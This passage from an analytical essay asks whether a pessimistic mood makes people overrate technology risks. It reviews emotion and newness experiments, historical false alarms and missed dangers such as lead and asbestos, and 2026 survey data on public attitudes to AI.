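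In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated the research on temperament with 780 Americans. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Participants answered questionnaires about how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful they generally were. They then compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events, such as developing cancer or doubling their income, with those of others of their age and gender. They also chose between safe and risky programs for dealing with an imaginary pandemic.

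Five of the seven main predictions succeeded, and Chambers (2024) described the results as mixed when recommending the work in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. When Lu and colleagues held the other emotions constant, fearful people were more pessimistic overall and angry people more optimistic. But angry people were more optimistic only about good events, and they also thought bad events were more likely to happen to them.

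Without these statistical controls, optimism about avoiding bad events correlated with fear at −0.36, anger at −0.28 and happiness at +0.38. Anger, like fear, therefore went with pessimism about bad events, which include harm from a technology. This supports premise 2 better than the original finding does, since it suggests that a gloomy public might expect more harm even if its main feeling is anger.

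The fearful participants expected misfortune but were no less willing than others to choose the risky pandemic program. This conflicts with Lewis's assumption that people who expect misfortune avoid risk.

Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that induced fear and anger, so their results show a correlation between temperament and expectations but do not establish that one causes the other. People with poor health or insecure jobs may be fearful because of their circumstances, and they may also be right to expect more misfortune than most people.

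Surveys of attitudes to science seldom identify the feeling behind an answer. A European who no longer believes that science makes life easier might be frightened, angry or merely disappointed. Disappointment resembles the response to being told that a technology has low benefits, and in the affect heuristic experiments, passages that said this did not raise judged risk.

### New technologies and familiar ones

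Hanson's version of the bias hypothesis, in which people fear change, could be true even if people are not in a bad mood. They might prefer the technologies they are used to. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, investigated this in four studies with 2,454 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The first study used aerogel, an extremely light, porous material that few people have heard of. Half of the participants read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and the other half read that it was invented 15 years after. Someone born in 1980, for example, would see a date of either 1965 or 1995. Everyone also read that aerogel was now widely used, and then rated its effect on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). People rated it higher if they believed it was older than they were. The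 difference was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

Matthew Fisher says in Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022) that the other three studies covered more than 60 real technologies. Participants' age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude to it, and they were more skeptical of technologies that had arrived later in their lives. This evidence is harder to interpret than the aerogel experiment because, as Fisher concedes, older people might just be better placed to criticize any single technology, such as the smartphone.

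Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the aerogel experiment with 396 Americans. The average rating was 1.15 among people who believed that aerogel was older than they were and 1.04 among the rest. The difference, 0.10 standard deviations, is small enough to be due to chance. Some participants had already heard of aerogel and may not have believed the date. Excluding them and those who got the date wrong afterwards hardly changed the result.

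Wu reasonably calls this a failure to replicate, but it does not refute the original study. The 95 percent confidence interval, −0.10 to 0.30, includes the original estimate of 0.25, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect a real effect that large about three times in ten. The two experiments had almost the same number of participants, and averaging their results gives an effect of about 0.17, or a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale.

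Even participants in Wu's study who thought aerogel was invented after they were born rated it positively on average. They knew almost nothing about it except that it was a fairly recent invention in wide use, and they assumed it did more good than harm, which is the opposite of techno-pessimism. On this evidence, newness makes people slightly less favourable to a technology but doesn't make them expect harm from it.

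Personal experience seems to matter as well. In December 2019, 1,500 American adults marked which items on a list of technologies and social changes they thought were corrupting the young, and which they had experienced while growing up. Social media drew the most blame, from 74 percent of all participants but only 66 percent of those who had grown up with it. Across the list, people were about 9 percentage points more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it. The gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting for the fact that some items get more blame from everyone.

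The survey compared each person's answers about different items, so a general tendency of older people to complain about the young can't explain the gap. But the people who grow up with a technology are often those whose families already liked it. Participants also read in the questionnaire that children seem to be in decline and were invited to explain why, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they would have blamed technology without that prompt.

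Preferring older technologies can be sensible. Fisher suggests that it preserves things that have stood the test of time. Forty-five years of use without noticed harm is better evidence that a material is safe than 15 years. The preference is a bias only if it goes beyond what this evidence justifies. One sign of bias would be people giving weight to their own year of birth, which has no bearing on whether a material is safe. In the aerogel experiment, however, the technology that was older than the participant was also 30 years older than the alternative, so the comparison does not fully separate bias from a sensible preference for a longer record of use.

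If people everywhere prefer the technology they grew up with, that preference can't by itself explain a specifically Western pessimism. It also can't explain a change in 1914 or the 1960s, unless something else changed at the same time. It therefore fits Hanson's account much better than Landau-Taylor's.

Age might explain some differences between countries. Fisher speculates that societies with many old people will be especially cautious about technology, which could make Europe more cautious than India. But Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and, in Nisbet and Nisbet's comparison, few reservations about science. The aerogel experiments and the survey about corrupting influences can't test Fisher's idea, because none of them compared countries.

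### From the laboratory to society

A sad newspaper story affects its readers for perhaps a few minutes, whereas the pessimism in the bias hypothesis has supposedly lasted for decades. People might get used to a lasting mood, so that it stops influencing their judgments. Or its influence might grow as pessimistic people seek out pessimistic books and friends. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, an emotion keeps influencing judgment until the problem that caused it has gone. A lasting worry could therefore have a lasting effect, but the problem behind a supposed century of Western pessimism is hard to identify. No experiment can settle the matter directly, because researchers can't randomly assign people to decades of pessimism.

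Evidence about temperament, such as Lu and colleagues', does concern lasting feelings, but it is correlational. Their participants were also estimating their own chances of illness or success, and people may think quite differently about what will happen to society.

Most of these experiments also measured ratings, which can't be converted into probabilities. A person who raises their rating of nuclear power's risk from 6 to 7 out of 10 might now think that the chance of a serious accident is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, or 50 percent instead of 40. Johnson and Tversky's experiments are more relevant to the bias hypothesis because their participants estimated how often things happen. If a gloomy mood raised every such estimate by half, someone who would otherwise have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent would say 3 percent. That bias would be far smaller than the differences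 between experts' estimates.

The participants were mostly students and people who answer surveys online, and probably few of them knew much about uranium mining or food preservatives. Experts can rely on more than their feelings. They also have more time, and the Australian students who could take their time showed a weaker link between their judgments of risk and benefit. But Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely on feelings when a judgment is complex, and forecasting what AI will do over several decades is very complex. Education may not offer much protection either, since the 63 people with doctorates in the 2019 survey were also more likely to blame technologies and social changes that they had not grown up with.

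Experts might also feel differently about AI than the public does. Many of them presumably chose the field because they found it exciting. If they use the affect heuristic as other people do, liking AI would lead them to judge it less dangerous, and their assessments would be too optimistic.

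## Were past warnings about technology too dark?

Past warnings have been right about some kinds of harm much more often than about others. People have repeatedly predicted that new media would ruin the young, that machines would leave most workers without jobs, and that civilization was about to collapse, and so far they have mostly been wrong. Warnings about poisonous products have a much better record, and governments often ignored them for decades. Even when a warning was too dark, general pessimism about technology was seldom the obvious reason.

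A *false alarm* is a warning of serious harm from a technology that would not have done that harm even if everyone had ignored the warning. A *missed danger* is a serious harm that a technology did because nobody warned of it or nobody acted on a warning. If premise 3 is right, and a dark mood made people see danger too readily, the past should contain many false alarms and few missed dangers.

### New media and the young

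In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported on a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and compared these children to alcoholics. By then Americans owned 44 million radios, up from 1.5 million in 1923.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) places Preston in a long series of such panics. Eighteenth-century critics thought novels were addictive and made readers reckless and immoral. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to many children's maladjustment. His work helped bring in legal restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression continued. A US task force later named television violence as a major cause of violent behavior, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

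Orben divides these episodes into four stages. The public becomes worried about a technology that is spreading fast, and often blames it for other changes, such as a rise in youth crime. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again from the crude question of whether the new technology is bad for children. Before they produce useful results, a newer technology arrives and public concern shifts to that.

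The boldest of these predictions were surely wrong. If more than half of American children had been addicts in 1941, people would have noticed the consequences by 1960. But Orben points out that research did not end any of these worries. People lost interest in them without establishing that radio was harmless. A small harm, such as a few minutes' less sleep each night, could easily have escaped notice, because about nine in ten New York households had a radio by 1936, leaving few children without one for comparison. Orben doesn't conclude that today's worries are baseless, and expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that does serious harm.

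Some of these fears are also too old to come from a mood that began in 1914. Philosophers in ancient Greece thought that writing might damage society. That fits Hanson's explanation, a general fear of change, better than Landau-Taylor's.

### Machines and jobs

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces the fear of machines from the eighteenth century to the present. In 1772 the economist Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see mechanical sawmills, because they would take work from thousands of people. In 1821 David Ricardo, who had once thought machinery good for everyone, wrote that replacing workers with machines was often "very injurious" to them. In 1935 Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them.

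The most precise forecast is one that Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval in 1995, in which a union leader predicted that within thirty years 2 percent of the world's labor force would be enough to produce all the goods anyone needed. In 2025, farming alone still employed about a quarter of the world's workers.

Mokyr and colleagues judge that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. Nineteenth-century machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created whole industries, such as telegraphy, which economists of the time hardly considered possible.

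The machines did hurt many people, though. After 1815 factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting in Britain, and most home workers' incomes fell while factory wages rose. By one estimate, British wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 percent higher than in the 1780s. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. A weaver in 1815 who expected machines to ruin weavers was right, but the machines did not impoverish workers forever.

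Economists were also less gloomy than a selection of their worst predictions suggests. In 1767 Sir James Steuart argued that machines would cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and that this unemployment would be temporary but the gains lasting. By the early twentieth century most economists held roughly this view, which was about right.

Mokyr and colleagues also observe that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was weak, as in the 1930s, the 1970s and the years after 2008. This is the best historical evidence that mood affects such judgments. But someone who blamed machines for unemployment in 1935 was also responding to a real problem. Millions of people were out of work, and the mistake was about the cause. Another economist at the Department of Labor, Edna Lonigan, lived through the same slump and wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little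 to do with machines".

### Lead, asbestos and other poisons

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the reply from the company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, to the service's questions. He expected the average street to be so free of lead that nobody could detect it, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

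In late 1924 the public learned that at least eleven workers making the lead additive had died, and New York State banned leaded petrol for a time. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be in almost universal use before anyone recognized the danger. His prediction came true, and between 1930 and 1976 about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005). The United States and Europe began to phase it out only in the 1970s and 1980s, although experts in the 1920s knew of an alcohol additive that worked equally well. Lead harms children's brains, and scientists have found no safe dose.

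Warnings about asbestos came even earlier. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, starts in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 but had prosecuted only two offenders by 1968. It decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's report. Around 2000, researchers projected that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years.

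Even the people who gave these warnings around 1900 underestimated the danger. Deane and the French inspector described lung damage among workers who breathed a great deal of dust. Nobody knew until around 1960 that a few months' exposure could cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears forty years later and kills within a year.

At first, nobody warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Midgley also invented these, in the late 1920s. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* classes the damage they did before 1974 as a complete surprise. Tobacco's history is closer to that of asbestos. By the mid-1950s Richard Doll and other epidemiologists had linked smoking to lung cancer, but most Western governments took decades to restrict it. Smokers had grown up with cigarettes, so the delay is what one would expect if people trust familiar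 products too much.

Companies with a financial interest also helped to keep assessments optimistic. General Motors paid for the government's animal experiments on leaded petrol, and the company selling the additive obtained the right to comment on and approve the reports before publication. In the 1950s the directors of Turner Brothers, a British asbestos firm, tried to suppress Doll's finding that long-serving workers had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Western societies underestimated the dangers of lead and asbestos for most of the century, despite any pessimism they felt after 1918.

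These cases come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 studies. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* reports that a second volume added 20 more in 2013. The agency chose cases in which people had ignored warnings, so the collection shows that missed dangers happen and can be terrible, but not that they outnumber false alarms. For the first volume, the editors did ask industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

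### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that they then checked each case against scientific reviews by international bodies, turned to national agencies where there were none, and read the journals themselves as a last resort.

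A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. The verdicts on the 88 cases were as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
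| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were about food irradiation, a return of swine flu in 1976 and a return of a corn disease in 1971. The last two were not warnings about technology. In the swine flu case, the damage came from a technology, the vaccine. The US government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped when doctors linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease.

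The result is embarrassing for the critics of regulation, since nearly a third of the dangers they had dismissed were real. But the 4 false alarms among the 88 warnings include only those that led a government to restrict something, so they don't show how often warnings in general are false. The scare over the MMR vaccine, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children, was also a false alarm. Large studies found no link with autism, but in the meantime many British parents had left their children unvaccinated. The scare isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine.

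Showing that something is harmless is also very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified just one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 unregulated ones turned out to be harmless, 47 of the 88 cases would be false alarms. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5 percent to just over half, even among cases that critics had picked out as false.

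Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. They sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or took the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of danger. Some verdicts do look arbitrary. The list classes mad cow disease as uncertain, although the European Environment Agency's first volume had included it as a danger that people missed. Still, Cox's objection doesn't apply to the clearest cases, such as ozone damage, acid rain and the effect of second-hand smoke on the lungs.

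In the two genuine false alarms about technology, regulators were responding to evidence that turned out to be misleading, not to a general pessimism. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and scientists learned only later that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in people. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968 because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Bias is a more plausible explanation for what happened next with irradiation, when many shoppers kept refusing irradiated food after the World Health Organization had declared it safe in 1981. Their refusal had a financial cost, since the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

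### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

People who think the West is too fearful of technology often cite nuclear power. Its opponents feared accidents that would kill huge numbers of people. The worst accident so far was at Chernobyl in 1986. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation from the accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that include tiny doses across Europe run into the tens of thousands. Even by those higher estimates, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, which kills through air pollution in normal operation.

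That comparison was harder to make in advance. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 American report that put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year of operation. For a country with 100 reactors, this means one such accident, on average, somewhere between every two and a half years and every 250 years. With experts so uncertain, a worried citizen in 1975 was not obviously irrational.

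The harm done by caution depends on how many reactors it prevented. The policy scholar John Graham blames the halt in American reactor construction after Three Mile Island, in 1979, for the country's dependence on fossil fuels. But utilities had already delayed 57 of their 191 planned or unfinished reactors by September 1974, and 122 of them fourteen months later. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner say that public opposition was only part of the reason.

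They are less convincing when they cite the high price of nuclear electricity as one reason the fear was not overblown. An expensive technology can still be safe, and safety rules may have raised the price. People probably feared radiation too much compared with coal smoke, and wherever that fear led a country to burn more coal, it caused deaths. Nobody can say how many without knowing what the utilities would have built otherwise.

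The main fear about genetically modified (GM) crops was that the food would make people ill. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner listed GM organisms among their uncertain cases. Three years later, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found no sign that food from existing GM crops was less safe than other food. Some environmental worries were better founded, since weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers spray on GM fields.

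The warning about the health effects of GM crops now looks like a false alarm, and heeding it meant giving up the crops' benefits. In 2014, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that adopting GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries than in rich ones. Well-fed Europeans therefore lost fairly little by rejecting the crops, but the loss was potentially much greater for poor farmers whose governments followed Europe's example, and who had little say in the matter.

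### Famine, war and collapse

In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The decade's famines, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, were terrible but killed far fewer people than that, and the world's population grew by about 700 million. The book is an odd example of a warning about technology, because Ehrlich thought modern medicine and farming had let the population grow too large, but he was wrong largely because he underestimated how much new varieties of wheat and rice would increase harvests.

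Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay gives an earlier example. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization and that air power would be the main cause. The war came seven years later and killed about 7 percent of Europeans, which Landau-Taylor compares to the toll of the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to regain their populations.

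Baldwin was right that there would be another war and that air forces would destroy cities, but wrong about how much of civilization would survive. Most predictions of this kind have failed in the same way, by exaggerating a real danger. A milder forecast than Baldwin's, that tens of millions would die, would have been correct, so these failures are a poor reason to expect no harm.

### Why nobody can simply count the cases

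Counting the correct and mistaken warnings on record does not reliably show which were more common, because people do not collect warnings at random. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that wants governments to hold off on regulating generative AI, recalls alarms over the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema that later faded. Suppose that people had issued 100 warnings and half were correct. A writer who collected the ones that now seem funny would find the 50 false warnings, while a public health agency that collected ignored warnings would find the 50 true ones.

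People also stop thinking of a warning as fear of technology once it has proved right. Nobody now calls Lucy Deane a technophobe, for example. A complete count would also have to include the technologies that nobody warned about. Most of them did little harm, so people were usually right not to warn about them, but with CFCs they were wrong for more than forty years.

Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, governments agreed in 1987 to cut their production, and the worst damage never happened. In 1994 the book *Eco-Sanity* was already calling ozone damage a false alarm. Similarly, scientists found in the 1970s that the nitrites in bacon and other cured meats can form substances that cause cancer. American regulators ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the reaction, and within about a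 year nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of those substances. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

Landau-Taylor's treatment of pollution has this problem. The essay lists pollution among the disasters that failed to arrive, but also says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, at some expense. Many of those who gave the warnings had asked for that cleanup.

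Anyone whose prophecy fails can claim that the warning worked. The claim is credible only if people acted on the warning and their action was enough to explain the outcome. It holds up well for CFCs, but not for Ehrlich, who wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever emergency programs anyone began, or for Baldwin, since the disarmament talks failed and the war took place.

A further problem is that nobody would be alive to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. If 1,000 civilizations each had a 50 percent chance of going extinct, about 500 would survive, and historians in all of them could truthfully report that every past prediction of their extinction had been wrong. Surviving historians would report the same if the risk had been 1 percent. Humanity's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

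This problem does not excuse failed predictions about comics, jobs or famine, since plenty of people would have been left to describe the damage. Nor does it apply to disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, so the fact that no technology has yet caused one is evidence that they are uncommon. For extinction, near misses are more informative than survival because they leave witnesses and records. To learn how dangerous nuclear weapons have been, historians can study false alarms of incoming missiles and ask how close anyone came to firing back.

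## What shapes public opinion about AI

Americans have approved of science more than Europeans have, yet they are now more negative about AI than continental Europeans. A general Western pessimism about technology can't easily explain that. People's views of science and technology do predict their views of AI, which gives premise 4 some support, but Westerners' views of science and technology are mostly favourable. Politics, worries about jobs and other causes particular to AI fit the recent polls better.

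### The polls of 2026

Between April and July 2026, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft. In 34 of the countries, more people expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Americans feel worried about AI and only 36 percent think it will mostly help their country. In Singapore, 77 percent of those who know about AI expect it to help.

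Many people in rich Western countries use AI every day and worry about it anyway, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high worry in Western countries but optimism across the survey as a whole. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, and that this worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". That conclusion is premature, since Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France. People can also worry about AI and still view it favourably. In Canada, 64 percent of people who know about AI say it worries them, but positive feelings are more common than negative ones.

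In a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, and respondents were also pessimistic about its effect on inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The expectation of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The United States was the third most pessimistic country, with 71 percent of Americans expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*).

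How negative Americans appear depends partly on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of US adults, all using random samples. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 percent did. Another 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked whether AI was good or bad for society. 57 percent said bad and 42 percent said good, a ratio of about 1.4 to one (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

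These questions measure somewhat different things, but the comparison suggests that most people who choose a middle answer would call AI good if they had to take a side. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Still, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared.

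Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. That is probably right, but the answers don't show how large they think the risk is, so the poll can't show that the public overestimates it.

Pew has asked Americans about concern and excitement every year since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first year. Park gives the percentages:

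| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Both equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| Mainly excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI. Concern then stayed level through June 2026, when Pew carried out the latest survey in the table.

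Answers to other survey questions have become more negative. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), on Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults, reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years has risen sharply, driven especially by young adults.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). When NORC asked a year earlier whether science changes our way of life too fast, only 29 percent agreed. The questions are worded differently, but a gap this large suggests that many people object to the speed of AI in particular rather than to change in general.

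### Optimism about science and opinions of AI

The most direct evidence on premise 4 comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs that now asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 national samples, from interviews that began in 2024 or 2025. AI was called good by 19,389 people and bad by 14,414. Most of the rest had not heard of AI or had no opinion, and the main analysis left them out.

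Flanders and Nungsari used a machine-learning model to predict each person's opinion of AI from 287 other survey items, on topics such as education, religion and trust in government. They did not include each person's country in the model's inputs. They trained the model on 64 percent of the people, tuned it on 16 percent, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent.

The best single predictor of whether people called AI good or bad was whether they thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Given a randomly chosen person who called AI good and another who called it bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the science question, it was still right about 75 percent of the time. General optimism about science therefore helps predict someone's opinion of AI, but answers to the other questions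 provide most of the same information.

The same question was an unusually consistent predictor across countries. Flanders and Nungsari built ten separate models for each country, and in 20 of the 24 countries the question was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the models. The next most consistent predictor, gender, met that standard in only five countries.

To measure the strength of the link, they compared people within the same country, holding constant ten other attitudes and circumstances, such as confidence in institutions and economic resources. They did this for three groups of countries with similar values. The last column below shows how much more likely a person was to call AI good if their optimism about science was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more optimistic than five-sixths of the people in their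 country.

| Group | Countries | Called AI good, among those with an opinion | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and socially liberal | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
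| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Negative, but too uncertain to rely on |

A 14-point difference is large for a single attitude. The analysis was exploratory, so some of its smaller findings may only reflect how the researchers grouped people and countries, but the result for science optimism held up in all their checks.

The link would appear if a general mood about technology affected opinions of AI, but also if people were being consistent. Someone who has concluded from the history of vaccines and electricity that technology usually does good has a reason to expect good from AI. That optimism would come from weighing evidence, well or badly, rather than from a mood. The influence could also run the other way, since a translator who has lost work to AI might decide that technology makes the world worse. Or financial security might make people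 more hopeful about both technology and AI. Flanders and Nungsari did not interview anyone twice or manipulate anyone's mood, so they claim only an association.

Most Westerners think that science does more good than harm, and the secular group, which contains all the Western countries in the study, was more optimistic about science than the other two groups. If general feelings about science do affect opinions of AI, they would therefore make most Westerners view AI more favourably than they otherwise would, which is the opposite of what the bias hypothesis claims.

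Countries also don't follow the pattern found among individuals, which links optimism about science to favourable views of AI. People in the four religious countries were the least optimistic about science but the most favourable to AI. Part of the reason may be that more people there than in the other two groups of countries had not heard of AI, particularly in Egypt and Indonesia, so the favourability figure covers a more selective set of people. Even so, one can't infer a country's opinion of AI from its general feelings about science.

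Broad values were even less informative. Flanders and Nungsari sorted everyone into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. Between 49 and 62 percent of each group called AI good, and differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in opinion. The groups should have differed much more if a shared outlook on life determined what people think of AI.

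### Where the idea of a Western mood fails

In 2026 the polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries of continental Europe. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of continental Europeans.

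Americans are more negative about AI than continental Europeans, although general attitudes to science would have predicted the opposite. When surveys last compared the two groups closely, in 2001, Americans were more enthusiastic about science. Continental Europeans are not enthusiastic about AI either. In Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad, and many of them may yet become as negative as Americans.

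Worry about AI extends beyond the West. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. IT-Online listed the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece as the most worried countries. Brazil is a doubtful member of the West on most definitions, and Germany and France, which are clearly Western, are not on the list.

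Bias also does not easily explain the timing. American concern about AI rose by 14 points in a year. If the link that Flanders and Nungsari found were entirely causal, and applied to concern as it does to calling AI bad, such a rise would have required optimism about science to fall by about one standard deviation. The average American would have become as pessimistic about science as the gloomiest sixth of the population used to be. Surveys from 2018 and 2025 show no such fall. Decades-old pessimism might have produced this concern only once a frightening technology arrived, but then the arrival of AI, and what people saw it do, would explain the timing.

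Young Americans have changed their minds about AI the most. According to Pew figures in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of people under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 25 to 11 percent. Young people are now slightly more concerned than the average adult, although they should be the most comfortable with AI if people prefer the technologies they grew up with, as the aerogel experiment suggested.

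The political parties have also changed places. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints a Pew analysis. A year later, in figures Roser cites, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were mainly concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a September poll, where 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A standing pessimism about technology would not by itself make the parties change places within five years. A Republican president took office in January 2025, and partisan feeling about the government's approach to AI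 may partly explain the shift, though these polls can't confirm it.

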